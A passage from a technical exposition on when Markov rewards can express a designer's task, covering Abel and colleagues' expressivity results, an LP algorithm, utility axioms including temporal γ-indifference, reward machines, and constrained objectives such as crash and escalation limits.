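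Suppose a reward gave 12 and 21 higher values from the start than 11 and 22. If either 12 or 21 were not optimal from every state, changing one of its actions would produce a policy at least as good from the start. But changing one action in either policy gives 11 or 22, and both are worse. So 12 and 21 must both be optimal from every state. Then both actions are optimal in both states, which makes 11 and 22 optimal too and contradicts the assumption.

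The same argument works with more than two states. It applies to any two policies that differ in at least two states, because changing the action in one state cannot turn one policy into the other. For larger sets, Abel and colleagues derive a general requirement that holds for both equal and range realisation. It must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The four policies on the grid do not meet this requirement, because they differ from one another in every cell.

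A Markov reward can single out a pair of deterministic policies only if the two differ in a single state. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. Only 324 of those pairs meet this requirement, so a Markov reward can single out at most a tenth of them all.

The main theorem of the 2021 paper is that, for each of the three ways of stating a task, some environments have a task that no Markov reward realises. In 2026, Abel and Ho informally restated the theorem as holding for every finite environment, which is stronger than what the paper proved and not quite true. In an environment with one state, Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest, so every acceptable set is expressible. The 2021 paper says only that inexpressible sets "likely exist" whenever there are at least two states and two actions.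 The argument from policy improvement shows that they do, since such an environment always has two policies that differ in two states. The restatement is therefore wrong only for environments where the agent has at most one real decision to make.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Alice can check whether her set is expressible with an algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which either produces a suitable reward or reports that there is none. The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the numbers that make some quantity as large as possible while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. Here those numbers are the rewards. For equal realisation, the algorithm has four steps.

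1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. For every acceptable policy and every fringe policy, compute the discounted frequencies with which it visits each state, or takes each action there. They make each policy's value a linear function of the unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least a margin ε.
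4. Make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, return the rewards that achieve it. Otherwise report that no reward exists.

The rewards also need upper and lower limits, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin. The published pseudocode leaves these limits out. For range realisation, Alice drops the equations and requires each acceptable policy to beat each fringe policy.

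In the two-step environment without discounting, let the rewards lie between −1 and 1. If Alice accepts only 11, the fringe is 12 and 21. The best rewards are 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, which give 11 a value of 2 and the fringe policies a value of 0. The program doesn't constrain 22, which gets a value of −2. If Alice accepts 12 and 21, the fringe is 11 and 22. Each fringe policy must fall short of the accepted ones by ε, so the sum of the fringe values must be 2ε less than the sum of the accepted values. The two sums are equal, so ε cannot exceed 0 and the algorithm reports failure.

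If every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable policy, then so is every other unacceptable policy, as 22 was in the first case. This follows from policy improvement. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of single changes, none of which lowers the value from the start state. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because otherwise a series leading to it from an acceptable policy would pass through the fringe, where the value would be lower. A series from an unacceptable policy to the optimal one must therefore also pass through the fringe, so the policy it starts from is no better than some fringe policy.

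This keeps the program small. With n states and k actions, each acceptable policy has n(k − 1) neighbours, so it has eight when there are four states and three actions. (The paper limits the fringe to k policies for each acceptable one, which omits the number of states, but the correct count is still small enough for its conclusion to hold.) The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of Alice's list. The list can be very long, though, since there are kⁿ deterministic policies.

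When the algorithm reports failure, the problem may be how the designer described the environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, suggests using the algorithm to detect states that contain too little information for the task.

The method extends to several environments with the same states and actions, since Alice can pool the constraints from all of them and look for one reward that satisfies them all. She may not find one, even if her set is expressible in each environment separately. In an example from Abel and colleagues, each run first sends the agent to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and Alice wants action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent following an acceptable policy ends up in state 1. In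 the second environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the agent ends up in state 2. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second, so no single reward of this kind works in both. The conflict disappears if the reward may also depend on the action, because Alice can then reward the right action in each state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for those richer rewards.

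### Rewards with only a few values

The algorithm works only if rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice may use only the rewards 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard. A fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody knows one. The proof covers tasks stated as a list of comparisons between policies, with a reward that depends on the state the agent arrives in.

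Their proof turns logic puzzles into reward problems. Each puzzle has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, and each clause names three variables or their negations. To solve it, one must choose values for the variables so that every clause contains something true. In slightly simplified form, the translation gives the agent a single choice, after which it lands in an end state with a reward of 0 or 1:

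- Action A leads to one end state and action B to another. Alice requires B to be better than A, so their rewards must be 1 and 0.
- Each variable has an end state for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to each of them half the time. Alice requires this action to be better than A and worse than B, so exactly one of its two end states has reward 1.
- Each clause has an action that leads to its three end states with equal probability. Alice requires this action to be better than A, so at least one of the three has reward 1.

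A suitable reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the translation fails, because Alice can satisfy every requirement without solving the puzzle by giving both end states of every variable a reward of ½.

### A list of permitted actions in each state

The algorithm decides one set at a time, whereas *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes all the sets of optimal policies, covering both randomised and deterministic policies. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a non-empty list of permitted actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that take only permitted actions.

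One direction of the proof uses the lists to define a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others, which makes exactly those policies optimal. For the other direction, any reward determines lists that permit, in each state, the actions with the highest expected return if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. These highest returns are the same for every optimal policy, so the lists don't depend on which optimal policy one starts from.

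Under this rule, the actions listed for one state cannot depend on what the agent does in another. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, both actions are on the list in both states, so 11, 22 and every policy that randomizes between the two actions are also optimal. Skalse and Abate apply the same reasoning to moving in a constant direction, and point out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

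The rule can fail when values count only from the starting state, because an optimal policy can then specify bad actions for states it never reaches. In a variant of the two-step environment, action 1 in the first state ends the run. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for action 1 in either state gives 11, 12 and 21 a value of 1 and 22 a value of 0. Alice can therefore make exactly these three policies optimal, even though no lists of permitted actions describe this set. The rule holds as stated if every policy reaches every state, or if "optimal" means optimal from every state.

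Where it holds, few sets allow equal realisation. With four states and three actions, there are seven possible lists for each state, so only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of the 81 deterministic policies are expressible. But designers don't choose acceptable sets at random, so a typical task may still be expressible. Under the same condition, a single deterministic policy is always expressible, and so is any task that amounts to avoiding certain actions in certain states.

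Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as a ranking of all policies. They argue that training in a complicated environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so a reward with the right optimum can still favour the wrong policy among those that training might produce. This is also a reason to care about range realisation, which ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. But range realisation does not rank the unacceptable policies by how bad they are, and an agent that has not finished learning may well be following one of them.

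### How often random sets are expressible

Abel and colleagues also measured how common inexpressible sets are in small environments. For each data point, they drew 200 random acceptable sets and ran the algorithm on each, once for equal and once for range realisation. The environments had a discount factor of 0.95, with four states and three actions unless one of those numbers was being varied. They varied, among other things, the number of states from two to six and the number of acceptable policies from one to five.

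Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and range realisation succeeded clearly more often than equal realisation. The expressible fraction fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues consider the second trend the most striking, but they warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they used.

To control how alike the policies were, they started from a random reference policy and tossed a biased coin for each state. On heads, they replaced the action in that state with a random one. A set of acceptable policies can be expressed only if its members are connected by changes to one state at a time, so a pair that differs in two or more states is inexpressible in any environment. With four states, three actions and a random action that may match the original, a reference policy and one variation on it have about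 a 98 per cent chance of differing in at most one state if the coin lands heads a tenth of the time. If it always lands heads, the chance is only 11 per cent.

A second experiment tested whether a learning agent can use the rewards that the algorithm finds. It used the grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, which also contains a goal and a fire. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never step towards a neighbouring fire and rely on slipping to get past it. Over 50 runs, an agent trained with the designed reward quickly learned to match one of the two. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's behaviour stayed slightly different from both on average, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The comparison is little evidence of which reward is better in general, since the designed reward was built from the policies Alice accepted.

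### Several rewards with a limit on each

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, explains the same failures geometrically and asks whether using more than one reward would avoid them. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted state-action frequencies. Choosing a reward and a minimum value then means drawing a flat boundary between the acceptable policies and the unacceptable ones. For a finite list of policies, this separation is range realisation.

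Such a boundary exists if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones, which means that the convex hulls of the two groups of points do not overlap. The condition is necessary because of linearity. If two such mixtures had the same frequencies, every reward would give them the same value, but a reward that separated the sets would put the acceptable mixture at or above the minimum and the unacceptable one below it. In the two-step environment, the even mixture of 12 and 21 has the same frequencies as the even mixture of 11 and 22, so no reward can separate the two sets. Miura suggests that acceptable sets like this one violate the independence axiom, while Bowling and colleagues hold that this one violates their axiom about timing.

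With several rewards, Alice can set a minimum for each and accept every policy that meets all of them, without maximising anything. Miura uses two rewards to single out 12 and 21 in a version of the environment that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 2 earns 1 of the first reward and −1 of the second, and action 1 earns nothing. The minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of times that the agent takes action 2 must lie between 2 and 8. This number is 0 for policy 11 and 10 for policy 22, so both fail, while 12 and 21 fall within the limits.

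Several rewards are enough if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as some mixture of acceptable ones. This condition is much weaker because each unacceptable policy can have its own boundary, so Alice never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. A single boundary often excludes several of them. For deterministic policies the condition almost always holds, since the frequencies of a deterministic policy are never a mixture of different achievable frequencies. It fails only when an acceptable policy has exactly the same frequencies as an unacceptable one, for example when the two differ only in a state that neither reaches.

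Miura's guarantee does not extend to agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between 11 and 22 follows an unacceptable policy on every run, but its average discounted count of action 2 is 5, which is well within the limits. If Alice wants to accept 12 and 21 but rule out a coin toss between them, she cannot do so by adding more rewards, because the toss meets any minimum that both policies meet.

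## How the choice of outcomes decides which axiom is broken

Miura suggests that accepting policies 12 and 21 but not 11 and 22 violates independence, while Bowling and colleagues point to a violation of their axiom about timing. Both can be right, because Miura represents a policy by its state-action frequencies, while Bowling and colleagues represent it by its lottery over histories.

### Outcomes as frequencies

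Suppose Alice prefers 12 to 11 and 21 to 22. She hasn't ranked any mixtures, but independence determines how she must rank some of them. Mix each policy in the first pair with 21, and each policy in the second pair with 11, always half and half:

½·12 + ½·21 ≻ ½·11 + ½·21

½·11 + ½·21 ≻ ½·11 + ½·22

The mixture on the right of the first line is also on the left of the second, so transitivity gives

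½·12 + ½·21 ≻ ½·11 + ½·22.

Both of these mixtures take action 1 half the time in each state. If only a policy's frequencies matter, the two mixtures are the same object, and Alice would have to prefer it to itself. So no ranking of frequencies can agree with her about the four policies and also satisfy transitivity and independence. The argument doesn't use completeness or continuity, so giving up either of them would not resolve the conflict.

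Alice could rank policies by how close their expected number of 2s is to 1. Policies 12 and 21 are then perfect, while 11 and 22 are each off by 1. This ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, but it violates independence. Alice prefers 21 to 22. If she mixes each of them half and half with 11, the mixture containing 21 has an expected count of ½ and the mixture containing 22 has an expected count of 1, so she prefers the mixture containing 22.

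### Outcomes as histories

The contradiction disappears if Alice ranks lotteries over histories. The mixtures ½·12 + ½·21 and ½·11 + ½·22 have no history in common, so she can prefer one to the other. For example, she can give histories 12 and 21 a utility of 1 and histories 11 and 22 a utility of 0. Ranking lotteries by expected utility then satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

It is also easy to turn into a history-based reward. The first action earns nothing, and the second earns 1 if it differs from the first. Policies 12 and 21 then have a value of 1 and the other two have a value of 0, so Alice achieves equal realisation. A coin toss between 12 and 21 also has a value of 1, which is a problem only if she cares whether a coin toss decides between them.

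The task therefore violates independence when outcomes are frequencies but not when they are histories. It still has no Markov reward when outcomes are histories, so some other condition must fail in that case.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues identify this condition. They build finite histories out of steps, each made up of an observation and an action. If t is a step and A is a lottery, t·A is the lottery that puts t in front of every history in A. Each step t has its own discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, which applies to everything after it. A discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

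The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every step t and all lotteries A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

This means that the difference in utility between t·A and t·B is γ(t) times the difference between A and B. The mixtures are a way to state this using preferences alone. If someone is indifferent between an even mixture of A and D and an even mixture of B and C, then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Uneven mixtures can express other ratios between the two differences.

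For example, suppose A has utility 10 and B has utility 4, and t has reward 1 and discount ½. Then t·A has utility 6 and t·B has utility 3. The mixture on the left has weights 2/3 and 1/3, so its utility is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4, or 5⅓. The mixture on the right has utility 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10, which is also 5⅓.

With a discount of 1, the axiom concerns a fair coin flip between two histories, one of which has the extra step t in front. The agent must not care which history t delays, even if one is much better than the other.

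The Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if expected utility represents them and the utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where h is any history, r(t) depends only on the step t, and the empty history has a utility of 0. The rewards are unique apart from a positive scale factor.

In the proof, the first four axioms provide the utility function u, and r(t) is defined as the utility of the one-step history t. Setting A to h and B to the empty history in the fifth axiom, then multiplying by 1 + γ(t), gives the formula. Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)·u(h) is the same for every h, and rearranging this equality for two histories gives the fifth axiom.

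Researchers who want a single discount for all steps use narrower versions of the axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues state one for histories, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) states another for lotteries over returns.

### Why the two tasks fail

To show that the opposite-actions task violates the fifth axiom, Bowling and colleagues consider only runs that start with action 1. Alice prefers history 12 to history 11, so she must prefer action 2 in the second state. A reward for action 2 in that state would express this preference, so a contradiction appears only when we also consider runs that start with action 2.

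Let x₁ and x₂ be the one-step histories in which the agent takes action 1 or action 2 in the second state. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discounts that follow action 1 and action 2 in the first state. The fifth axiom gives

u(12) − u(11) = γ₁·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

u(21) − u(22) = γ₂·[u(x₁) − u(x₂)].

Alice's preferences make both left-hand sides positive. Since discounts cannot be negative, the first equation requires x₂ to be better than x₁, and the second requires the opposite. Alice never said how she ranks x₁ and x₂ on their own, but no ranking would satisfy both equations.

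Negative discounts would resolve the conflict. Suppose action 2 gives a reward of 1 in either state, action 1 gives none, and the discount is 1 after action 1 but −1 after action 2. Then 12 and 21 have a value of 1, and 11 and 22 have a value of 0. The fifth axiom rules out this solution because a negative discount reverses the ranking of everything that comes later.

The two equations also connect this diagnosis to Miura's. If γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, adding the equations gives u(12) + u(21) = u(11) + u(22), the identity that rules out a Markov reward. The fifth axiom then makes ½·12 + ½·21 exactly as good as ½·11 + ½·22. Someone who works with frequencies has already assumed this by treating the two mixtures as the same object, so only independence and transitivity can still fail.

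The task with the unreachable state contradicts only the assumption that policies are ranked by the lotteries they produce. Under that assumption, Alice would have to be indifferent between policies 21 and 22, because they produce the same lottery. The axioms do not apply to this conflict because they constrain only how lotteries are ranked.

### Earlier versions of the theorem

Two earlier papers derived similar formulas from different choices of outcomes. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses "prospects", pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis argues that a history alone is not enough, because it leaves out what the agent would have done in a dangerous region it risked entering but never reached. A policy alone isn't enough either, because which of two policies is better may depend on the current state.

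Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the earlier history. To the usual four axioms he adds three more:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions requires indifference between two policies that generate the same process from a given state.
- Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after taking it.
- Horizon continuity requires the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another to approach the value of never switching, as n grows.

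The result is a formula for the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, Π)].

Here R is a reward, E is the expectation over the next state s′, and Γ is a discount that depends on the state and action. Γ may exceed 1 for some actions, provided that the distant future matters less and less overall. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. The utilities satisfy all seven axioms, yet any fixed-discount reward that fits the agent's other options ranks two of the paths in the wrong order.

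*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses finite histories as outcomes and needs only one extra axiom, memorylessness, which requires that putting the same past in front of two lotteries never changes how they are ranked. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so utility is the sum of the rewards.

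Bowling and colleagues show that both axioms are closely related to theirs. Additivity corresponds to a discount of 1 for every step, and memorylessness corresponds to any positive discount, including those above 1. Their statement of the second result also allows a discount of 0, which is not quite right. A discount of 0 means that nothing after the step matters, so two lotteries that differ in value become equally good when the step comes before them, and memorylessness rules this out. Shakerinava and colleagues later added an exception for such steps.

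Alice's two tasks violate a different condition in each framework:

| What Alice ranks | Accepting 12 and 21 violates | Accepting 21 but not 22 when the second state is unreachable violates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Independence or transitivity | The assumption that only frequencies matter |
| Histories (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | Memorylessness | The assumption that histories determine the ranking of policies |
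| Histories (Bowling and colleagues) | Temporal γ-indifference | The assumption that histories determine the ranking of policies |
| States paired with policies (Pitis) | Dynamic consistency | Irrelevance of unrealizable actions |

In the last row, when Alice plans a run that starts with action 1, she wants action 2 in the second state, and when she plans a run that starts with action 2, she wants action 1 there. Both first actions lead to the same state, where dynamic consistency allows only one ranking of the two continuations. The preference that conflicts with that ranking violates an axiom rather than an assumption because a prospect includes the policy, so Pitis needs an axiom to make unreachable parts of the policy irrelevant.

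### The cost of memory

The only obstacle to expressing the opposite-actions task is that a Markov reward cannot depend on earlier actions, so Alice can fix this by recording the first action in the state. She splits the second state into two versions, one for runs that began with action 1 and one for runs that began with action 2. In each version, she rewards the action that differs from the first one, and this reward is Markov in the larger environment.

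There are now three states and eight deterministic memoryless policies, four of which produce history 12 or 21. Any of these four can be reached from any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the acceptable set. The set therefore meets the requirement it failed in the original environment.

Bowling and colleagues propose a similar remedy for designers who observe more than the agent does. The designer's observations can include a record of the past, and the fifth axiom then applies to steps that contain this record. Pitis gives a general way to construct the record, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all future plans the same way after both. This can produce infinitely many new states even when the environment has finitely many. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states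 its axioms for continuations paired with an updated record, so an agent can consistently want action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2.

The record can often be small. A reward machine is an automaton that moves between a few internal states during a run and issues rewards accordingly. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes an agent that sees an image of a grid with several items on it. The image shows whether the agent is on an item now, but not which items it has already visited. The agent's observation and the machine's internal state together form a state that is Markov for the task. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn reward machines from data instead of building them by hand, without specifying in advance which events matter. They test their method in two small simulated worlds.

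The opposite-actions task needs one bit of memory. An arbitrary utility over histories may need far more, because a run of 30 choices between two actions has over a billion possible histories, and each could have its own utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that with memorylessness, two numbers per transition are enough. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history.

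A utility with no structure is also hard to learn. If the utility of each history is unrelated to the others, an agent that has tried a million histories has learned nothing about the utility of the next one. Pitis defends his extra axioms by arguing that without strong assumptions about preferences, an agent could infer little from past experience.

When all five axioms hold, however, Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for finding the rewards and discounts. The designer only has to rank single steps and steps repeated twice, and say which gambles between the best and worst of these are as good as each of the others. If a step has a utility of 4 when it happens once and 6 when it happens twice, its reward is 4 and its discount is ½, because 4 + ½ × 4 = 6. (This doesn't work for a step with no reward, because repeating it adds nothing whatever the discount is.)

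Bob also needs the record. Suppose Alice rewards opposite actions but Bob can't remember his first action, so he takes action 1 with probability p in the first state and q in the second. His expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If he starts with a fair coin in each state, this is ½, and it stays at ½ if he changes only one of the coins, so he can't learn how to improve by adjusting one coin at a time. If he remembers the first action, he can quickly learn to take the other one next.

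Subramani and colleagues describe arbitrary functions of histories as generally intractable to optimise. Reward machines are a compromise between expressiveness and tractability. They often represent conditions from temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually" and "until". Abel and Ho classify temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward and compatible with dynamic programming, the standard method of planning backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

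### Putting the policy in the outcome

A designer who likes histories 12 and 21 equally but insists on a coin toss between them violates independence even when outcomes are histories. She too can satisfy independence by making the outcomes more detailed. If the environment tosses the coin and the history includes the result, she can give a utility of 1 to histories with a toss and 0 to those without.

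But the history does not show whether the coin was fair. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time can produce the same history as a fair one. If the designer cares about the probabilities themselves, she has to include them in the outcome. When the agent makes its own random choices, those probabilities are part of its policy.

We can define an outcome as a history together with the policy that produced it. The designer can then assign any score v(π) to each policy π and use it as the utility of every outcome that includes π. When the agent follows π, every possible outcome includes π, so the expected utility is v(π). If she wants the agent to choose the fair coin toss between 12 and 21, she can give that mixture a score of 1 and give both 12 and 21 a score of 0. To forbid it, she can swap the scores.

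Both rankings satisfy independence, as does every other ranking of policies by a numerical score. The axiom still constrains one gamble, in which a coin decides between "history 12, produced by policy 12" and "history 21, produced by policy 21". But no policy can produce this gamble, because an agent that tosses a coin between 12 and 21 is following neither policy in the sense that the labels record. Independence therefore excludes nothing that the agent could do.

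The designer also can no longer work out the value of a mixture from the values of its parts, as she could with a utility function, so she has to score every randomised policy separately. Those scores may not carry over to a new environment, whereas a ranking of histories does.

Including the policy in the outcome makes independence empty only when a mixture of policies counts as a separate outcome with a utility of its own. Pitis includes the policy in every prospect, but he treats a policy that randomises as a lottery over the policies it randomises between. Independence then still requires a mixture's utility to be the weighted average of its parts' utilities, so a designer who insists on the toss violates it.

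### What belongs in an outcome

Defenders of independence say that outcomes should include whatever the agent cares about. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues against the axiom, discusses a 2012 defence by Benja Fallenstein. For Fallenstein, an outcome contains all the information that matters to the agent's ultimate values and nothing else. If an agent cares how a choice was randomised, as a parent who wants a fair draw between two children does, the outcome should therefore include the randomisation. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly replies that winning no money is a different outcome if it comes with the extra disappointment of having been very likely to win.

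The essay objects that this reply makes the axiom unfalsifiable. If outcomes can include any feature of the situation, no pattern of choices could count as a violation, so the axiom can't show that anyone's choices are irrational. If outcomes are tangible things such as money or lives saved, the axiom has content, but people's choices violate it.

Outcomes can also be histories, which contain much more than amounts of money, but independence still rules out some rankings of lotteries over them. An agent that objects to stealing can give a lower utility to histories that include a theft, and a person can do the same with histories that end in disappointment. Theft and disappointment happen in some runs and not in others, so outcomes can include them without making the axiom empty.

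A risk that never materialised is harder to include in the outcome, because the run may not show how large it was. Fallenstein's rule allows the outcome to include the probabilities if the agent cares about such risks, and the agent then satisfies independence. But this does not show that the agent should value a gamble at the average of the values it would give each prize if it received that prize for certain, because a prize won in a gamble now counts as a different outcome from the same prize received for certain.

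A designer also has to consider whether anyone can compute the reward from what happens. Alice can check from a single run that the second action differed from the first. To check that a coin was fair, she has to inspect the coin or toss it many times. To reward an agent for its choice probabilities, she needs access to its policy or enough runs to estimate it.

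## Requirements on how often something happens

Some requirements can't be checked against a single run. If Alice wants an agent to pass 15 per cent of its cases to a human, she can't tell from one case whether it meets her requirement, because passing the case on and keeping it are both acceptable. Her requirement concerns the probabilities in a lottery over histories. Many requirements of this kind violate independence even when outcomes are whole histories, unless each outcome also includes the policy.

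### Four requirements

Suppose an agent plays one round of rock, paper, scissors, and Alice accepts only the policy that makes each choice with probability 1/3, because an opponent could learn to exploit any other. She then strictly prefers a mixture to each of its parts, which independence forbids. Rewarding wins does not help because, as Szepesvári points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a player whose opponent chooses uniformly has expected winnings of zero whatever the player does. Both uniform play and always playing rock are then optimal.

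Suppose Alice runs the same policy on every robot in a warehouse. The robots may all keep left or all keep right, but she doesn't want each one to pick a side by coin toss, because robots would then meet head-on. Her preference violates independence, under which a mixture is never worse than its worst part. This conflict depends on taking one robot's history as the outcome. The history of the whole fleet includes the collisions, so if Alice uses that instead, she can penalise them directly.

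A third requirement is that a delivery vehicle may crash on at most 1 per cent of its trips, with all policies within the limit equally good. One policy crashes on 0.5 per cent of trips and another never crashes, so Alice is indifferent between them. If she mixes each evenly with a policy that crashes on 1.7 per cent of trips, the mixtures crash on 1.1 and 0.85 per cent. Only the second is within the limit, so she strictly prefers it, which violates the equal-preference version of independence.

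An agent that handles insurance claims must escalate between 10 and 20 per cent of them to a human. If it escalates fewer, too many errors get through, and if more, the staff can't keep up. A policy that escalates 15 per cent is an even mixture of one that escalates 5 per cent and one that escalates 25 per cent. As in rock, paper, scissors, the mixture is better than either policy alone.

The crash limit violates independence only because Alice treats all policies within the limit as equally good. If she always prefers a lower crash probability, the conflict disappears. A similar change can't fix the other three requirements, because they contradict independence whenever she prefers acceptable policies to unacceptable ones, however she ranks the acceptable ones.

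### Which shapes a reward can express

With only three possible histories, such as the agent's three choices in rock, paper, scissors, the lotteries fill a triangle. In a larger environment, the agent's policies can usually produce only some of the lotteries. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes the corresponding set of state-action frequencies for tasks of fixed length. This set is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, defined by two rules. No frequency is negative, and the agent acts in each state as often as it arrives there. The same description covers lotteries over histories if each partial history counts as a separate state, because the frequencies at the last step then give the probability of each complete history.

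Expected return is linear on this polytope, so the optimal lotteries always form a face, meaning a corner, an edge, a side or the whole shape. Every face is also the optimal set for some history-based reward. Equal realisation is therefore possible exactly when the acceptable lotteries form a face. A triangle's seven faces are its three corners, its three edges and the triangle itself. To show that the acceptable lotteries don't form a face, it is enough to find an acceptable mixture with an unacceptable part, or an unacceptable mixture whose parts are all acceptable.

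Range realisation allows the set of acceptable lotteries to take more shapes. The acceptable lotteries must be exactly those on the side of a single flat boundary where expected return is higher. Any mixture of acceptable policies must therefore be acceptable, and any mixture of unacceptable policies must be unacceptable.

Alice can also set minimums for several rewards and accept any policy that meets them all, as in Miura's scheme. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that finitely many such limits reduce the polytope of achievable frequencies to a smaller polytope. The table applies all three methods to the four requirements.

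| Requirement | Acceptable lotteries | Equal realisation | Range realisation | Several limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rock, paper, scissors | One point in the middle | No | No | Yes |
| Keep left or keep right, but no coin toss | Two corners without the points between them | No | No | No |
| Crash on at most 1% of trips | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Escalate 10–20% of claims | A band between two parallel boundaries | No | No | Yes |

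For rock, paper, scissors, Alice can require a probability of at least 1/3 for each choice, which leaves only the uniform policy. Escalation needs one lower limit and one upper limit. But no set of limits can forbid the coin toss between left and right while still allowing each on its own. The same is true of the toss between 12 and 21.

The crash limit has no equal realisation because the acceptable policy at 0.85 per cent is a mixture of one that never crashes and an unacceptable one at 1.7 per cent. This changes if Alice lowers the limit to zero. The policies that never crash form a face, and a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise makes exactly those policies optimal. Szepesvári rules out forbidden states in a similar way, with a reward of −1 in those states and a minimum expected value of zero. (He also sets the discount factor for this reward to zero, but then only the first state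 would count, so the factor has to be positive.)

### What a maximiser does with the crash limit

The same reward of −1 for a crash achieves range realisation for the 1 per cent limit. A policy's value is minus its crash probability, so acceptable policies have values of −0.01 or more and the others have lower values. But an agent that maximises this reward makes crashes as rare as it can, even when it is already within the limit. If it can stay parked, it may never make a delivery. Alice's acceptable set includes staying parked, because she does not require deliveries.

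She could add a reward of 1 for each delivery and subtract a penalty k for each crash. Suppose the agent has three policies for a trip:

| Policy | Deliveries | Crash probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Steady | 10 | 0.5% | 10 − 0.005k |
| Rushed | 14 | 1.7% | 14 − 0.017k |

If k is between about 334 and 2,000, the steady policy has the highest value, so the agent stays within the limit. But that range depends on the environment. If rushing yields 30 deliveries instead of 14, then at k = 1,000 the rushed policy is worth 13 and the steady one 5, so the agent rushes and crashes on 1.7 per cent of trips. The penalty sets how many deliveries a crash is worth, but doesn't require the crash rate to stay below 1 per cent.

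In the original environment, Alice can do better than the steady policy without breaking her limit. An agent that rushes with probability 5/12 and is steady otherwise crashes on exactly 1 per cent of trips and makes about 11.7 deliveries on average. No penalty makes this mixture the only optimal policy, because whenever it is optimal, both of its parts are optimal too. Alice has to state the limit separately from the reward to ask for this mixture.

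### Constrained objectives

A constrained objective can express such a requirement. The agent maximises one expected reward while keeping the expected values of one or more other quantities within set limits. In reinforcement learning, this problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. Szepesvári gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

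Take a robot with three options, each with an expected reward and an expected safety margin. The expected margin must be at least 0.

| Option | Reward | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | −1 |
| Idle | 0 | +1 |

We can turn the objective into a ranking by placing every lottery that meets the limit above every lottery that doesn't, and ordering those that meet it by reward. Careful then ranks above Fast, because Fast breaks the limit. If we mix each evenly with Idle, the mixture with Fast has a reward of 5 and a margin of 0, while the mixture with Careful has a reward of 1 and a margin of 0.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with Fast ranks higher. This reversal violates even the weakest version of independence.

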